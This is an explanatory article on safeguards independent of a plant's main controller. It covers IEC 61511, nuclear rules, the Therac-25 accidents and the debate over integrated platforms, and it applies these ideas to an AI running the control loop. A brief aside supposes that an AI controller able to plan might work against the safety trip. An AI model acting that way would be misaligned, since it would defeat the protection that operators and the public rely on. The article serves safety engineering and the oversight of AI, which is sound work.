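# Safeguards that work independently of a central AI controller, and the case for air-gapped fallbacks

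## What is an independent safeguard?

An independent safeguard is a system whose only purpose is to prevent or limit harm when a process leaves its safe limits, and which can do so without help from the main controller, the system that normally runs the process. One example is the relief valve on a steam boiler. Chemical plants, offshore platforms and nuclear power stations have many such safeguards, some electronic and some purely mechanical. In most plants the main controller is a conventional industrial computer, but it can also be a trained AI model, and the same terms apply in either case.

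Much of that vocabulary comes from process industries such as oil, gas and chemicals. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it into its standard 61511, and the first edition gives the main definitions (IEC, 2003). A second edition replaced the first in 2016, and CENELEC adopted it in Europe as *EN 61511-1* (2017).

### One pressure rise, layer by layer

A steel vessel in an example plant can safely hold gas at up to 10 bar, roughly ten times atmospheric pressure. Gas enters through an inlet pipe and flows out to the rest of the plant. Three layers keep the pressure within bounds. The figures are invented for illustration.

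| Layer | Pressure | What it measures with | What it acts through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | holds 8 bar | a pressure transmitter | a control valve on the inlet |
| High-pressure trip | acts at 9.2 bar | a second transmitter | a separate shutdown valve on the inlet |
| Relief valve | opens at 9.8 bar | the gas itself, pushing on a spring | a disc that lifts and lets gas out to a flare |

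The gap between the working pressure and the limit is realistic. Equinor's *Layered Safety System Architecture*, a document for users of process-simulation software, puts ordinary pressure control at 80 to 85 per cent of the maximum allowable operating pressure.

In the control loop, the main controller repeatedly compares the measured pressure with the target and opens or closes the inlet valve a little. The trip is a small safety instrumented system, the industry's name for the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state. Its logic can be a single rule. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) draw almost the same vessel, with a safety controller that contains only an "if, do" instruction. IEC (2003), in the guidance volume of standard 61511, advises setting the trip point above the normal operating range and below the dangerous one, with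 an allowance for instrument accuracy and response time.

Suppose the control loop's transmitter fails and keeps reporting 7.5 bar whatever the real pressure is. The controller opens the inlet valve to bring the reading up to 8. The reading does not change, so the controller opens the valve further. The plant also has an alarm at 8.7 bar to alert a human operator, but the alarm uses the same transmitter, so it does not sound.

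At 9.2 bar, the trip's own transmitter reports the true pressure. The trip's logic cuts the current to a solenoid, which releases the compressed air holding the shutdown valve open. A spring then closes the valve and stops gas from flowing in. If the valve jams halfway, the pressure keeps rising to 9.8 bar, when the gas lifts the disc of the relief valve and escapes to the flare. The relief valve needs no signal, computation or electricity. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) charts the same sequence of protections (normal control, operator, automatic trip, mechanical protection), with an explosion if all four fail.

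### Demands, safe states and fail-safe design

The pressure passing 9.2 bar is a demand, an event that requires the safeguard to act. Demands on a trip should be rare. In *Control systems*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classes a safeguard as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year. A trip can therefore be broken for months without anyone noticing, so plants test their trips on a schedule. By the IEC's definition, though, the failure of a safeguard that works on demand leads to a hazard only if the process or the main controller also fails. The safeguard is therefore useful to the extent that one failure does not cause the other.

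A safe state is a condition in which the process can remain without risk of serious harm. The vessel is in a safe state when its inlet is shut and its pressure is below the limit. IEC also requires the process to stay in that state until someone resets the system, unless the designers have specified otherwise, so that the plant does not restart with the fault still present. IEC notes that some processes are safe only while something continues to control them. One example is a vessel full of chemicals that react and give off heat. Closing the inlet does not stop the reaction, so the safeguard may have to keep cooling water flowing or inject a substance that stops the reaction. HSE calls such protection active, as opposed to passive protection, which only shuts something off, and warns that active protection depends heavily on utilities such as power and water.

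Fail-safe design means arranging a device so that its expected failures leave it in the safe position. The shutdown valve on the vessel needs air and current to stay open, so a spring closes it if a wire is cut, the power supply fails or an air line bursts. The drawback is spurious trips, in which a fault such as a loose connection stops a plant that is otherwise working properly. Fail-safe design also covers only the failures that the designers planned for. A spring cannot close a valve that has seized from corrosion, and a transmitter stuck at a believable value sends a signal that looks normal.

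### Redundancy without independence

Redundancy is having more than one way to perform the same function. Diversity is using different designs to perform that function, so that one design error does not defeat them all. European pressure-equipment law lists fail-safe modes, redundancy, diversity and self-diagnosis together. AFNOR Normalisation and UNM's *Guideline 5/8* (2012) clarifies that these are separate possible design principles, so not every safety device needs self-diagnosis.

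The vessel already has some diversity because its electronic trip and spring-loaded relief valve work by different means and so fail in different ways. HSE's *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers* recommends this pairing for that reason.

Independence takes more defining. For HSE it is the ability of a system to act alone, without depending on other protective measures, control systems or shared utilities, and without influence from them. IEC comes at it from the other end, through the idea of a dependent failure. Write P(A) for the probability that the trip fails when needed and P(B) for the same probability for the relief valve. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both is the simple product:

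P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

The failures of two safeguards are dependent if the probability of both failing differs from the product of their individual failure probabilities. Engineers worry about cases where it is higher. This happens when a single event can disable both safeguards, which is called a common-cause failure.

Adding redundancy to the vessel can add very little independence. Suppose the engineers replace the trip's single transmitter with three, and program the logic to act when any two read high. The trip now survives the failure of any one transmitter. But all three connect to the vessel through the same narrow tube, and one cold night wax plugs it while the pressure is 7.9 bar. The transmitters go on measuring the gas trapped in the tube, so they all give the same wrong reading. Buying one of them from a different manufacturer would not have helped, because the plug is upstream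 of the instruments. IEC's guidance makes the same point about pressure sensors from different makers that share the same type of connection to the process, saying the diversity "may be of limited value".

The problem is worse if the control loop's transmitter also uses that tube. The controller gets a reading of 7.9, just under its target, and keeps opening the inlet valve. The same plug now causes the pressure to rise and prevents the trip from detecting it. The wax that blocks the tube may also foul the relief valve. IEC gives almost exactly this question as an example for designers to consider, asking whether the plugging of relief valves can cause the same problems as the plugging of sensors.

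### What each kind of separation leaves shared

Independence is always independence from a particular cause of failure, and engineers have to build it part by part. The terms for these parts are not settled. World Nuclear Association's *Safety Classification for I&C Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* divides separation into physical, electrical, functional and communication independence, and lists separation among the concepts that regulators often define vaguely or inconsistently. On the vessel, the more concrete question is what the trip and the main controller still have in common once engineers have separated a given part.

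The most obvious mistake is for a safeguard to share a sensor with the controller, because one fault can then both cause the danger and disable the safeguard. In IEC's example, a tank's only level sensor fails and reads low, so the controller opens the filling valve and the high-level trip, which reads the same sensor, never acts. Separate sensors prevent this, but they can still fail together because they touch the same fluid, often use the same design of connection, and may have been calibrated by the same technician. IEC does allow a one-way link that sends the trip sensor's reading to the main controller through an electrical isolator. Comparing the two sensors' readings is a good way to catch one that has drifted.

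**Logic.** Some manufacturers sell equipment that runs control and safety programs on one processor, separated by software. 61508 Association (2023), a functional safety group, considers independence harder to demonstrate in that arrangement. Two separate units are better, but if they are the same model, they run the same built-in software and have the same bugs. HSE calls identical control processors that check each other "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure". Engineers may also program both units from one workstation, where anyone who can alter the control program may be able to alter the safety program too.

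HSE observes that actuators, the devices that move valves and switches, are often the least reliable part of a trip. Where the controller and the trip share one valve, IEC's guidance has the trip cut power directly at the actuator, so that its command overrides the controller's. This doesn't help if the valve is stuck. Two valves on the inlet would still share the pipe and whatever the gas carries through it.

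**Power.** Fail-safe design removes most of the need for an independent power supply, since a trip that closes on loss of power doesn't need its own supply to close. The relief valve needs no power at all. Active protection, such as an emergency cooling pump, still needs an independent supply. A pump on the same electrical supply as the main controller loses power when the controller does, and a standby generator helps only if it is reliable.

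**Communications.** IEC permits the two systems to exchange operating information provided that the exchange cannot compromise the safeguard. For example, the safeguard can usefully signal to the main controller that the trip has acted. A connection that also let the controller change the trip point could compromise the safeguard, so some designers prevent this with a data diode, hardware that physically passes data one way only. HSE also asks for separate cables and is wary of remote diagnostic links, because someone off site could accidentally change a safety setting through them. Even separate cables can burn in the same fire if they share a tray.

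**Design team.** According to Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems*, a strict reading of separation calls for different transmitters, logic and valves from different manufacturers, and different programmers. Yet the two teams normally work from the same study of the plant's hazards. If the study missed a way for the pressure to rise faster than the shutdown valve can close, both teams will follow it and build something inadequate. IEC counts errors in the safety specification among the causes of systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in design or procedure rather than from wear.

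**Maintenance staff.** One person with a badly adjusted test gauge can miscalibrate every transmitter on the site in an afternoon. Using different crews for the control loop and the trip reduces that risk, but both crews still answer to the same management, and a budget cut that postpones testing will postpone it for both systems. HSE lists procedures and personnel, along with power supplies and wiring routes, among the things that separate systems may share, and asks designers to state how they have achieved independence despite them.

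Complete separation on all seven counts is rare, and it has drawbacks. According to IEC's guidance, using the same technology on both sides can reduce maintenance errors, particularly when the alternative is equipment the staff have never handled. Separate but identical equipment protects well against random breakdowns, and using different equipment adds protection against a shared design flaw. Plant operators have to decide which of these risks is greater.

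### Isolating the AI, isolating the safeguard, and the off switch

When an AI is in charge of the control loop, people can also mistake "isolating" a dangerous AI, or keeping an off switch, for having an independent safeguard.

Isolating the AI means restricting what it can reach and what can reach it. An air gap, the absence of any network connection, is the extreme version. It may stop an outsider from tampering with the AI, or the AI from acting on distant systems, but it does not protect the vessel. The AI's job is still to operate the inlet valve, and a wrong command raises the pressure just as fast as before.

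If the safeguard is isolated from the AI, nothing the AI does can alter, delay or disable the trip. IEC's note on adequate independence was written with ordinary software in mind, but it fits well here. Under that note, neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor programming access to them should be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. Even if the AI had an open internet connection, the shutdown valve would still close at 9.2 bar. However, the trip responds only to pressure, so it can't stop the AI from leaking confidential data or ordering the wrong chemicals.

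A designer can also put AI inside the safeguard, though Myklebust and colleagues expect this only in rare cases. In the design they show, a supervisory component compares a trained model's outputs with a safe range, and a simpler backup, either human or conventional, takes over when the outputs fall outside it. This separates the backup's decisions from the model's, but the designer still has to check whether the sensors and valves are independent.

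An off switch differs from both because a person must press it. IEC normally calls for a manual means, such as an emergency stop button, of operating the trip's valves without going through the trip's logic. A button that sends a request to the AI's own software is not a separate safeguard. Even a properly wired button depends on somebody noticing the danger, deciding and acting in time, so HSE counts the operator as part of the safeguard, with a typical assumption of one failure in ten. In the pressure rise described earlier, the operator would have had no reason to press a working button, because the screen would have shown a steady 7.5 bar and no alarm.

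## Why not let the main controller do the protecting?

The main controller on the example vessel already has a pressure reading, a processor and a valve. An engineer could add one line to its program to shut the inlet at 9.2 bar, which would save the plant the price of a second transmitter, a second valve and a second set of logic. The argument for buying them anyway has four premises, and each has exceptions.

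### The four premises

The controller's own failure often creates the demand for protection. When the transmitter on the vessel stuck at 7.5 bar, the controller opened the inlet further. An extra line of code in that controller would have compared the same stuck reading with the 9.2 bar limit and done nothing. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) similarly says the main aim of layered protection in nuclear plants is that an initiating fault should not lead directly to an accident with nothing able to prevent it. Some demands start outside the controller. If a fire heats the vessel, or someone shuts a valve downstream, the controller may still be working and able to respond. The case for a separate trip is weaker in a plant where most of the danger comes from outside events like these.

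Anything the controller and the protection share may be unavailable when protection is needed. If one processor runs both and freezes with the inlet open, the pressure rises and the code that should stop it no longer runs. Sharing does little harm when the shared part can't create the need for protection or block the response. For example, both systems can write to one event log.

A simple device is also easier to verify. A trip that acts when two of its three transmitters read high has only eight combinations of high and normal readings, and a technician can try all of them in an afternoon. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on a series of radiotherapy accidents, Leveson (2017) recalls that engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove design errors before use. A program that runs many tasks at once can't be tested this thoroughly, because its behaviour can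 depend on the order and timing of events. ONR therefore expects a multi-part justification for any safety system based on a computer.

However, verification only shows that a device meets its specification. *Providing independent layers of protection with integrated safety systems*, a paper by Duran and Johnson published by the automation supplier ABB, reports that HSE traced 44 per cent of safety-system failures to inadequate specification. A trip can pass every test and still have the wrong pressure in its one rule. Simplicity helps a little here, because a reviewer can read the whole specification in one sitting and ask how the pressure was chosen.

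The last premise concerns incentives. A controller has a production target, and engineers tune it, or train it if it is an AI, to get more out of the plant. Running closer to the limit often helps. The trip has no output to improve, so nobody has a reason to make it slightly less cautious in exchange for a better result. The people around it still have production targets, and they can bypass a trip that stops the plant too often. But a bypass is a separate, deliberate act that a plant can log and forbid, whereas a thinner margin inside a controller's program may look like ordinary tuning. (A controller able to plan might work against the trip itself, which is a different problem.)

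### What a shared failure costs

Suppose the controller fails dangerously once every ten years on average, and the trip fails on 1 per cent of demands. If the failures are independent, the expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of controller failures also disable the trip. Those failures lead to an accident every time, and contribute 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year. The other 90 per cent meet a trip that works 99 times in 100, and contribute 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009. The total is 0.0109, about eleven times worse. With f for the rate of dangerous controller failures, p for the trip's probability of failure on demand and c for the shared fraction:

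accidents per year = f × [c + (1 − c) × p]

| Controller failures that also disable the trip | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 10% | 0.011 | 92 years |
| all | 0.1 | 10 years |

A shared fraction of only 1 per cent doubles the accident rate. At 10 per cent, cutting the trip's failures tenfold, to 0.1 per cent of demands, lowers the rate only from 0.0109 to 0.0101, while halving the shared fraction lowers it to about 0.006. The extra line of code in the main controller belongs somewhere in the lower half of the table, because it would still work if the control loop were badly tuned, but not if a transmitter stuck or the processor froze.

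These figures are invented, and in a real plant the shared fraction is the hardest of the three to measure. Leveson is sceptical of all such numbers. She writes that in every software-related accident she has investigated or read about over 30 years, decision-makers had earlier concluded from a probabilistic assessment that the accident could not happen. It is safer to use the formula to compare two designs than to forecast how either will perform.

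### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) moved protection from separate hardware into the main controller of its Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays it used a beam current about a hundred times greater, aimed at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter behind the target absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. The main hazard of any two-mode machine like this is that the strong beam can come on while the turntable is in the wrong position.

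AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to older machines that could work without one. The Therac-20 kept independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks that blocked operation unless everything was in place. When AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the outset, it decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The software both positioned the turntable and checked its position. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

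Hospitals and clinics installed eleven of the machines. Six patients received massive overdoses; a typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | severe hip injury; died of cancer that November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | lower, no figure | chronic skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery |
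| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | died of the overdose after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | up to 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | already terminally ill; died in April of complications related to the overdose |

The hospital physicist at Tyler worked out what had happened. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electron within the eight seconds or so that the software took to set the magnets. One part of the program picked up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, but another part missed it and kept the X-ray settings. The software didn't check that the turntable position matched the settings, so the strong beam reached the patient without being spread.

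The beam was too intense for the dose monitors, which gave a low reading. In the March accident, the console showed that 6 of the 202 requested units had been delivered and that the machine had paused. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second dose. As with the stuck transmitter on the vessel, the same failure created the danger and hid it from the person who might have stepped in.

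The Therac-20 contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to practise on it. After the Tyler accidents he traced the trips to unusual ways of editing the treatment settings, and then to the bug in the Therac-25, but on his machine the protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

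The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a software error, but only the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that protected against it. Accident history rarely offers so close a comparison. The case also shows a drawback of good interlocks, which contained the error so well that nobody knew about it for years, and AECL reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25. A plant can guard against this by investigating what failed each time a safeguard acts, even when no harm followed.

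People outside AECL asked for an independent check well before the deaths at Tyler. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended one for the turntable in September 1985, and the Canadian radiation regulator requested it that November. AECL instead blamed a small switch, modified the switch and the software, and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at Yakima later cited that claim as a reason they had not believed their first patient was overdosed.

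The second Yakima accident came from a different software error and changed the US Food and Drug Administration's position. According to Leveson and Turner, the agency concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. In February 1987 it asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine use until the machine had a hardware interlock on the turntable and other corrections. AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, regardless of what the software was doing.

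The company's later analysis closely followed two of the four premises. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, the analysts did not count on software to limit a fault that software had started. A consultant also inspected the code that controlled beam spreading and energy selection. He found no path that led to a wrong action, but the code was too complex for him to be highly confident in it after the inspection. AECL therefore fitted interlocks independent of the computer for both functions. The accidents also fit the premise about incentives, because AECL had shortened data entry after operators complained that it was slow, and the easier editing played a part in the accidents.

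Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, and investigators tied specific software errors only to Tyler and to the second Yakima overdose. Leveson and Turner also do not attribute the accidents to a single cause. One person had written the software, with very little documentation, and AECL had no proper way to follow up injury reports. Better practice in either area might have saved patients without any new hardware. But it would not have made the software error-free, and Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control.

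### Better information and conflicting commands

A controller has readings from the whole plant and a record of whether the plant is starting up, running or shutting down, while the trip on the vessel has only a single pressure reading. Duran and Johnson argue that this lack of information itself causes accidents. Safe limits change during start-up, so operators may have to bypass a trip with one fixed setting to get the plant running, and may then forget to remove the bypass. If control and protection run on one system, the limit can change with the phase of operation and the protection can come back on automatically.

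Forgotten bypasses are a real danger, but a limit that follows the controller's record of the plant can be wrong whenever that record is wrong. If the controller has wrongly logged a start-up, the limit loosens when the controller is already in error. A timer in the trip that cancels any bypass after an hour provides much of the same benefit. The controller's wider information is most useful for preventing demands on the trip, and the controller can still use it that way when the trip is separate.

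Sharing sensors is a harder case. Johnson works for Dow Chemical, and the paper describes a Dow oven in which two temperature sensors serve both the fuel controller and the high-temperature trip. Conventional practice would give one sensor to each. If both systems use the higher of the two readings, one sensor stuck at a low value can't give the controller a false low reading or keep the trip from detecting a high temperature. Two sensors have to fail before there is an accident, as in the conventional design, and the trip is needed less often. But both readings go through the same wiring, input electronics and selection program, so one fault there can affect control and protection together. Dow acknowledges the problem and sets its testing intervals by an analysis of such combined failures. Separate sensors, compared over the one-way link that IEC permits, avoid that shared path.

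Two systems can also issue contradictory commands. After the trip shuts the vessel's inlet, the pressure falls, and a controller that receives no signal of the trip opens its own valve fully to raise the pressure again. When an operator resets the trip, gas rushes in. To prevent this, engineers give the trip's command priority and signal the controller that the trip has acted, so that it can close its valve and wait. The priority rule is easy to accept on the vessel because a closed inlet is safe. In a process where stopping is dangerous, such as flight, a mistaken intervention can cause an accident, so the designer has to show that the safeguard's action is safe in every situation where it might act.

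### The dispute over integrated platforms

Few engineers now defend putting protection in an ordinary controller with no separation at all. The live commercial argument is about platforms that run control and safety programs side by side. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) distinguishes four arrangements:

- **Air-gapped**: separate logic units, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers.
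- **Interfaced**: the same, with a simple data link between the logic units.
- **Integrated**: separate logic units on a common network, sometimes with one workstation for both.
- **Common**: both programs in the same logic unit.

In 2017 the association described the air-gapped arrangement as a "legacy concept" and integrated systems as increasingly prevalent, while common ones were still few.

The fullest case for a common platform comes from staff at ABB, which sells one. Prew's *Integrated but separate*, an article in ABB's magazine from about 2008, lists savings on configuration tools, networks, spare parts, training and upgrades. The platform separates the control and safety programs logically rather than physically, giving each its own partition of memory that the other cannot reach. Operator screens can read safety data but ordinarily cannot change it, and an override works only after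 someone enables it by hand at the controller. TÜV, a German certification body, approved the design. Duran and Johnson add that suppliers can build diversity into one product by having separate teams program two different kinds of chip to do the same job in parallel. They also cite the reduction in maintenance errors that IEC concedes in its guidance, and argue that it matters more as experienced engineers retire.

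The case against comes from Creef, who works for a competitor, HIMA, which sells dedicated safety systems. In *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems*, he asks plant owners to look for "coupling factors", features that expose two systems to the same cause of failure. These include a shared network, a shared design team, a shared database of inputs and outputs, and a shared configuration tool, through which a bug or a mistake could reach both programs. His most useful point is that a safety system's certificate does not cover failures the system shares with the control system. The certificate confirms only that the safety system, taken alone, is good enough for a given level of risk.

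In the formula above, certification is mostly evidence about p, but the dispute is about c. Prew claims that the benefit of running the control program on high-integrity hardware outweighs the added common-mode risk, but he gives no figure for that risk. In his example, he credits the safety program with cutting risk by a factor of 1,000 and a protective function in the control program with cutting it by a further factor of 10. Multiplying these to get 10,000 is valid only if faults in the shared controller defeat both protections less than once in 10,000 demands. Creef has no figure for c either. He cites a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which found more common-cause failures in maintenance records from six facilities than the standard handbook had estimated. The study covered sensors and actuators, so it is only indirect evidence about shared processors.

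Both camps can also draw on the same HSE figures, which attribute 44 per cent of failures to bad specification and 20 per cent to changes after commissioning. Duran and Johnson take this breakdown as a reason to simplify the engineer's work with one set of tools. It equally supports keeping the safety program separate from the control program, which plants change far more often, according to the 61508 Association. Every edit to a shared unit could disturb the protection. The association regards integrated systems with separate logic units as comparable to air-gapped ones in this respect, and its doubts concern the common arrangement. It also warns that cyber risk rises with each step towards integration.

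AECL built the Therac-25 without a protected partition, a second programming team or a certified safety program. The machine's failure is therefore strong evidence against protection that isn't separated from control, but much weaker evidence against a modern platform that carefully separates the two. A pressure vessel controlled by such a platform would normally also keep its relief valve.

Dow's experience could be better evidence, because Dow buys these systems and has also built its own. It has combined control and safety on its own platform since the mid-1990s, in hundreds of installations, and reports that the approach is safe and cost-effective when properly designed. Over ten years, three hundred installations with one trip each would have about three accidents at the independent rate worked out earlier and about 33 at the rate with 10 per cent shared failures, so a fleet of that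 size is large enough to reveal the difference. But Dow's account appears in a supplier's marketing paper and gives no count of accidents or of trips that failed to act.

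## What do standards and regulators require?

Standards bodies, like both sides in the dispute over common platforms, don't know how often control and protection fail together. Many of their rules limit how much a designer may claim for protection that is not separate from control. Most of the established rules predate the idea of an AI running a plant, and much of what officials have since written about AI is advice.

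### Limits on what the control system can claim

IEC 61511 limits how much engineers may rely on a control system that does not itself meet the standard. The limits appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), which reproduces the first edition unchanged. Engineers must assume that such a system fails dangerously at least 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in eleven years. If they also count it as a layer of protection, the risk reduction they claim for it must be less than a factor of 10. To claim more, they must design the system to the standard's requirements.

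An ordinary controller can help protect a plant. Ed Marszal, president of the US consultancy Kenexis, has contributed to the related American standards committee since 1994. He describes an example in a podcast recorded in January 2025, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst. A safety trip puts out the flame, but relighting it is slow and disrupts production. The tubes usually survive for some minutes, so many operators delay the trip and have the control system turn the flame down to a minimum first. This makes the plant safer, but under the later edition that Marszal reads from, operators can claim that it reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most.

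The later edition also limits how many times a designer can count the same control system as protection in one accident sequence. If a control failure starts the sequence, only one protective function in the control system counts. If something else starts it, such as a failed pump, two can count. In the furnace example, if the flow controller fails, the designer can count either the minimum flame or the alarm that prompts the operator, but not both. Marszal adds that the minimum flame would probably not qualify anyway, because it relies on the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

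Marszal defends the limit of two with fault-tree analysis, which calculates how combinations of component failures lead to an accident. As an invented example, suppose that two protective functions share only a processor, which fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and that the separate parts of each function fail on 1 demand in 10. Both functions fail together on about 11 demands in 1,000, close to the 10 that full independence would give. Adding a third function lowers the figure to about 2 in 1,000, which is twice what independence would give, because the processor now accounts for half of the failures. The example shows why Marszal accepts a combined risk reduction factor of 100 for functions that share a processor but rejects 1,000.

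The limit still applies when a control system has a standby controller that takes over if the first one fails. Many systems have one, and suppliers often call this redundancy. According to a note in the standard, the standby is not independent, because the two controllers share a circuit board, built-in diagnostics and the mechanism that switches between them. The standby also takes over only if the system detects the first controller's fault.

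IEC is much less exact about separation. The likelihood that layers fail together must be "sufficiently low" compared with the protection they must provide, and engineers may generally assess this in words or numbers. They have to consider independence, diversity, physical separation and common causes of failure, but no clause sets a minimum distance or lists parts that must be separate. Marszal's own rule of thumb is to use separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves, sharing only the processor. The Bureau of Indian Standards text even allows control and protection to share a device whose failure would create the need for that protection, if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. An arrangement like Dow's shared temperature sensors would depend on that exception.

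These limits apply whatever technology the controller uses. An AI running the control loop on the example vessel would be part of the ordinary control system, so a protective rule inside it could be credited with a factor of 10 at most, however well it had performed in trials. Marszal's conditions for this credit include regular testing, documentation, security against tampering and control of changes. Frequent retraining would make the last condition hard to meet.

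The 2003 edition mentions AI directly in one clause about the logic unit of a trip. Plants may choose a programmable unit because it has worked well elsewhere, instead of buying one developed under IEC's stricter equipment standard. A unit chosen this way must not use AI if the trip has to cut risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

### Nuclear rules

IEC 61511 does not cover nuclear power. In the United States, the main requirements are the legally binding general design criteria in Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996) identifies which of these apply to the power, instruments and controls of safety systems.

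Criterion 22 concerns independence within the protection system. The system must not lose its protective function because of the effects of natural disasters, ordinary operation, maintenance, testing or accidents on its redundant channels, unless the designer justifies the design on another defined basis. Designers must also use diversity "to the extent practical".

Criterion 24 requires protection to be separate from control. The two may share a component, but if that component fails or a technician takes it out of service, the remaining equipment must still meet every requirement for a protection system, including that no single failure may disable protection. Suppose a reactor has three pressure channels and shuts down when any two read high, and one of the three also feeds the main controller. If that channel sticks at a low reading, the controller lets the pressure rise, and the protection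 system needs both remaining channels to shut the reactor down. One more failure would disable it, so the design does not comply. With a fourth channel, any two of the three remaining channels could shut the reactor down, so the system could still survive another failure.

The nuclear criterion is stricter than IEC 61511, which lets a plant share the component if it calculates that the risk is acceptable. Under the nuclear criterion, designers must assume that the shared component will fail and check what is left. The criterion still leaves room for judgement, because a separate sentence requires only that connections between protection and control be limited enough not to "significantly" impair safety.

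The detailed requirements come from engineering standards. The NRC incorporates versions from 1968, 1971, 1991 and 2018 into its rules, and which one a plant must meet depends partly on when it was licensed. Complying with a recognised standard is not always enough, because *10 CFR 50 App A* requires the designer to evaluate whether the standard is adequate and to supplement it where necessary.

The separation rule also depends on how much harm is possible. The NRC starts from the principle that most research reactors and other non-power facilities can pose an acceptably small risk to the public even if their protection systems are not separated from other subsystems.

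The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets similar design requirements for nuclear power plants in *SSR-2/1*, revised in 2016. Designers must prevent interference between protection and control systems by separating them, avoiding connections between them or making them functionally independent. If both systems use the same signal, the equipment that supplies it counts as part of the protection system and must meet the higher standard. The protection system must also be able to override unsafe actions by the control system. The IAEA's requirements generally do not bind national regulators, although many countries include them in their own rules. National regulators decide what counts as "suitable" functional independence.

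### Advice on AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, led the work. The agencies wrote that AI such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce false information that looks plausible.

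The warning doesn't extend to every trained model. The agencies associate language models mainly with office networks, where the models can work on data exported from the plant. Their examples for use closer to the equipment include small predictive models that run on local controllers, detect anomalies and help maintain a known safe state.

The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for triggering the failsafe, such as when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of safety or performance. The agencies leave the numbers to the operators. They also advise limiting the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, partly because an AI may respond too slowly for some processes.

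People are a weak fallback in some of the situations where the agencies rely on them. The guidance warns that problems can escalate before an operator notices, and that staff who depend on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Its remedies include training staff to check the AI against other instruments or their own senses. Such training would have helped with the stuck transmitter on the vessel, provided someone had looked at a second gauge before the pressure reached 9.2 bar.

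If the AI had handed over to a conventional control loop that used the same stuck transmitter, that loop would also have opened the inlet. The agencies suggest alternative sensors as one of several ways to add a point for human intervention when an AI is changing control logic, but they don't generally require a fallback to have its own sensor and valve. A plant could therefore follow their advice on reversion and still lack an independent safeguard.

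CISA and ASD's ACSC state that the guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties, so a plant that has to meet IEC 61511 or a nuclear criterion must still do so after adding AI.

### Three ways to justify an AI at a nuclear site

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, commissioned a more detailed analysis, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), from the safety consultancy Adelard. The analysis concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, because nobody can fully specify what the AI should do or test it thoroughly enough, except in the simplest applications.

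Adelard does not conclude that nuclear sites must avoid AI. British operators have to show that risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing them until the burden of further measures would far outweigh their benefit. An operator can make that case for the whole system, including its people and conventional equipment, without proving that the AI itself is reliable. Adelard identifies three claims an operator could make and expects most real systems to need a combination.

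**The plant can tolerate the AI's failure.** The AI may have no safety role, or conventional equipment may limit its outputs to safe ones. On the example vessel, a mechanical stop could keep the AI's inlet valve from letting in more than the outlet can always carry away, so nothing would need to check whether the AI's commands were correct. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be equally safe behind the same stop, so the operator must also show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment would.

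Tolerating failure is more complicated when the AI only gives information. A model that summarises the plant's logs has no connection to the trip, but an operator who believes a wrong summary may make an unsafe decision. Adelard therefore asks for careful proof of independence even here, and doubts that such proof is possible for a highly autonomous system.

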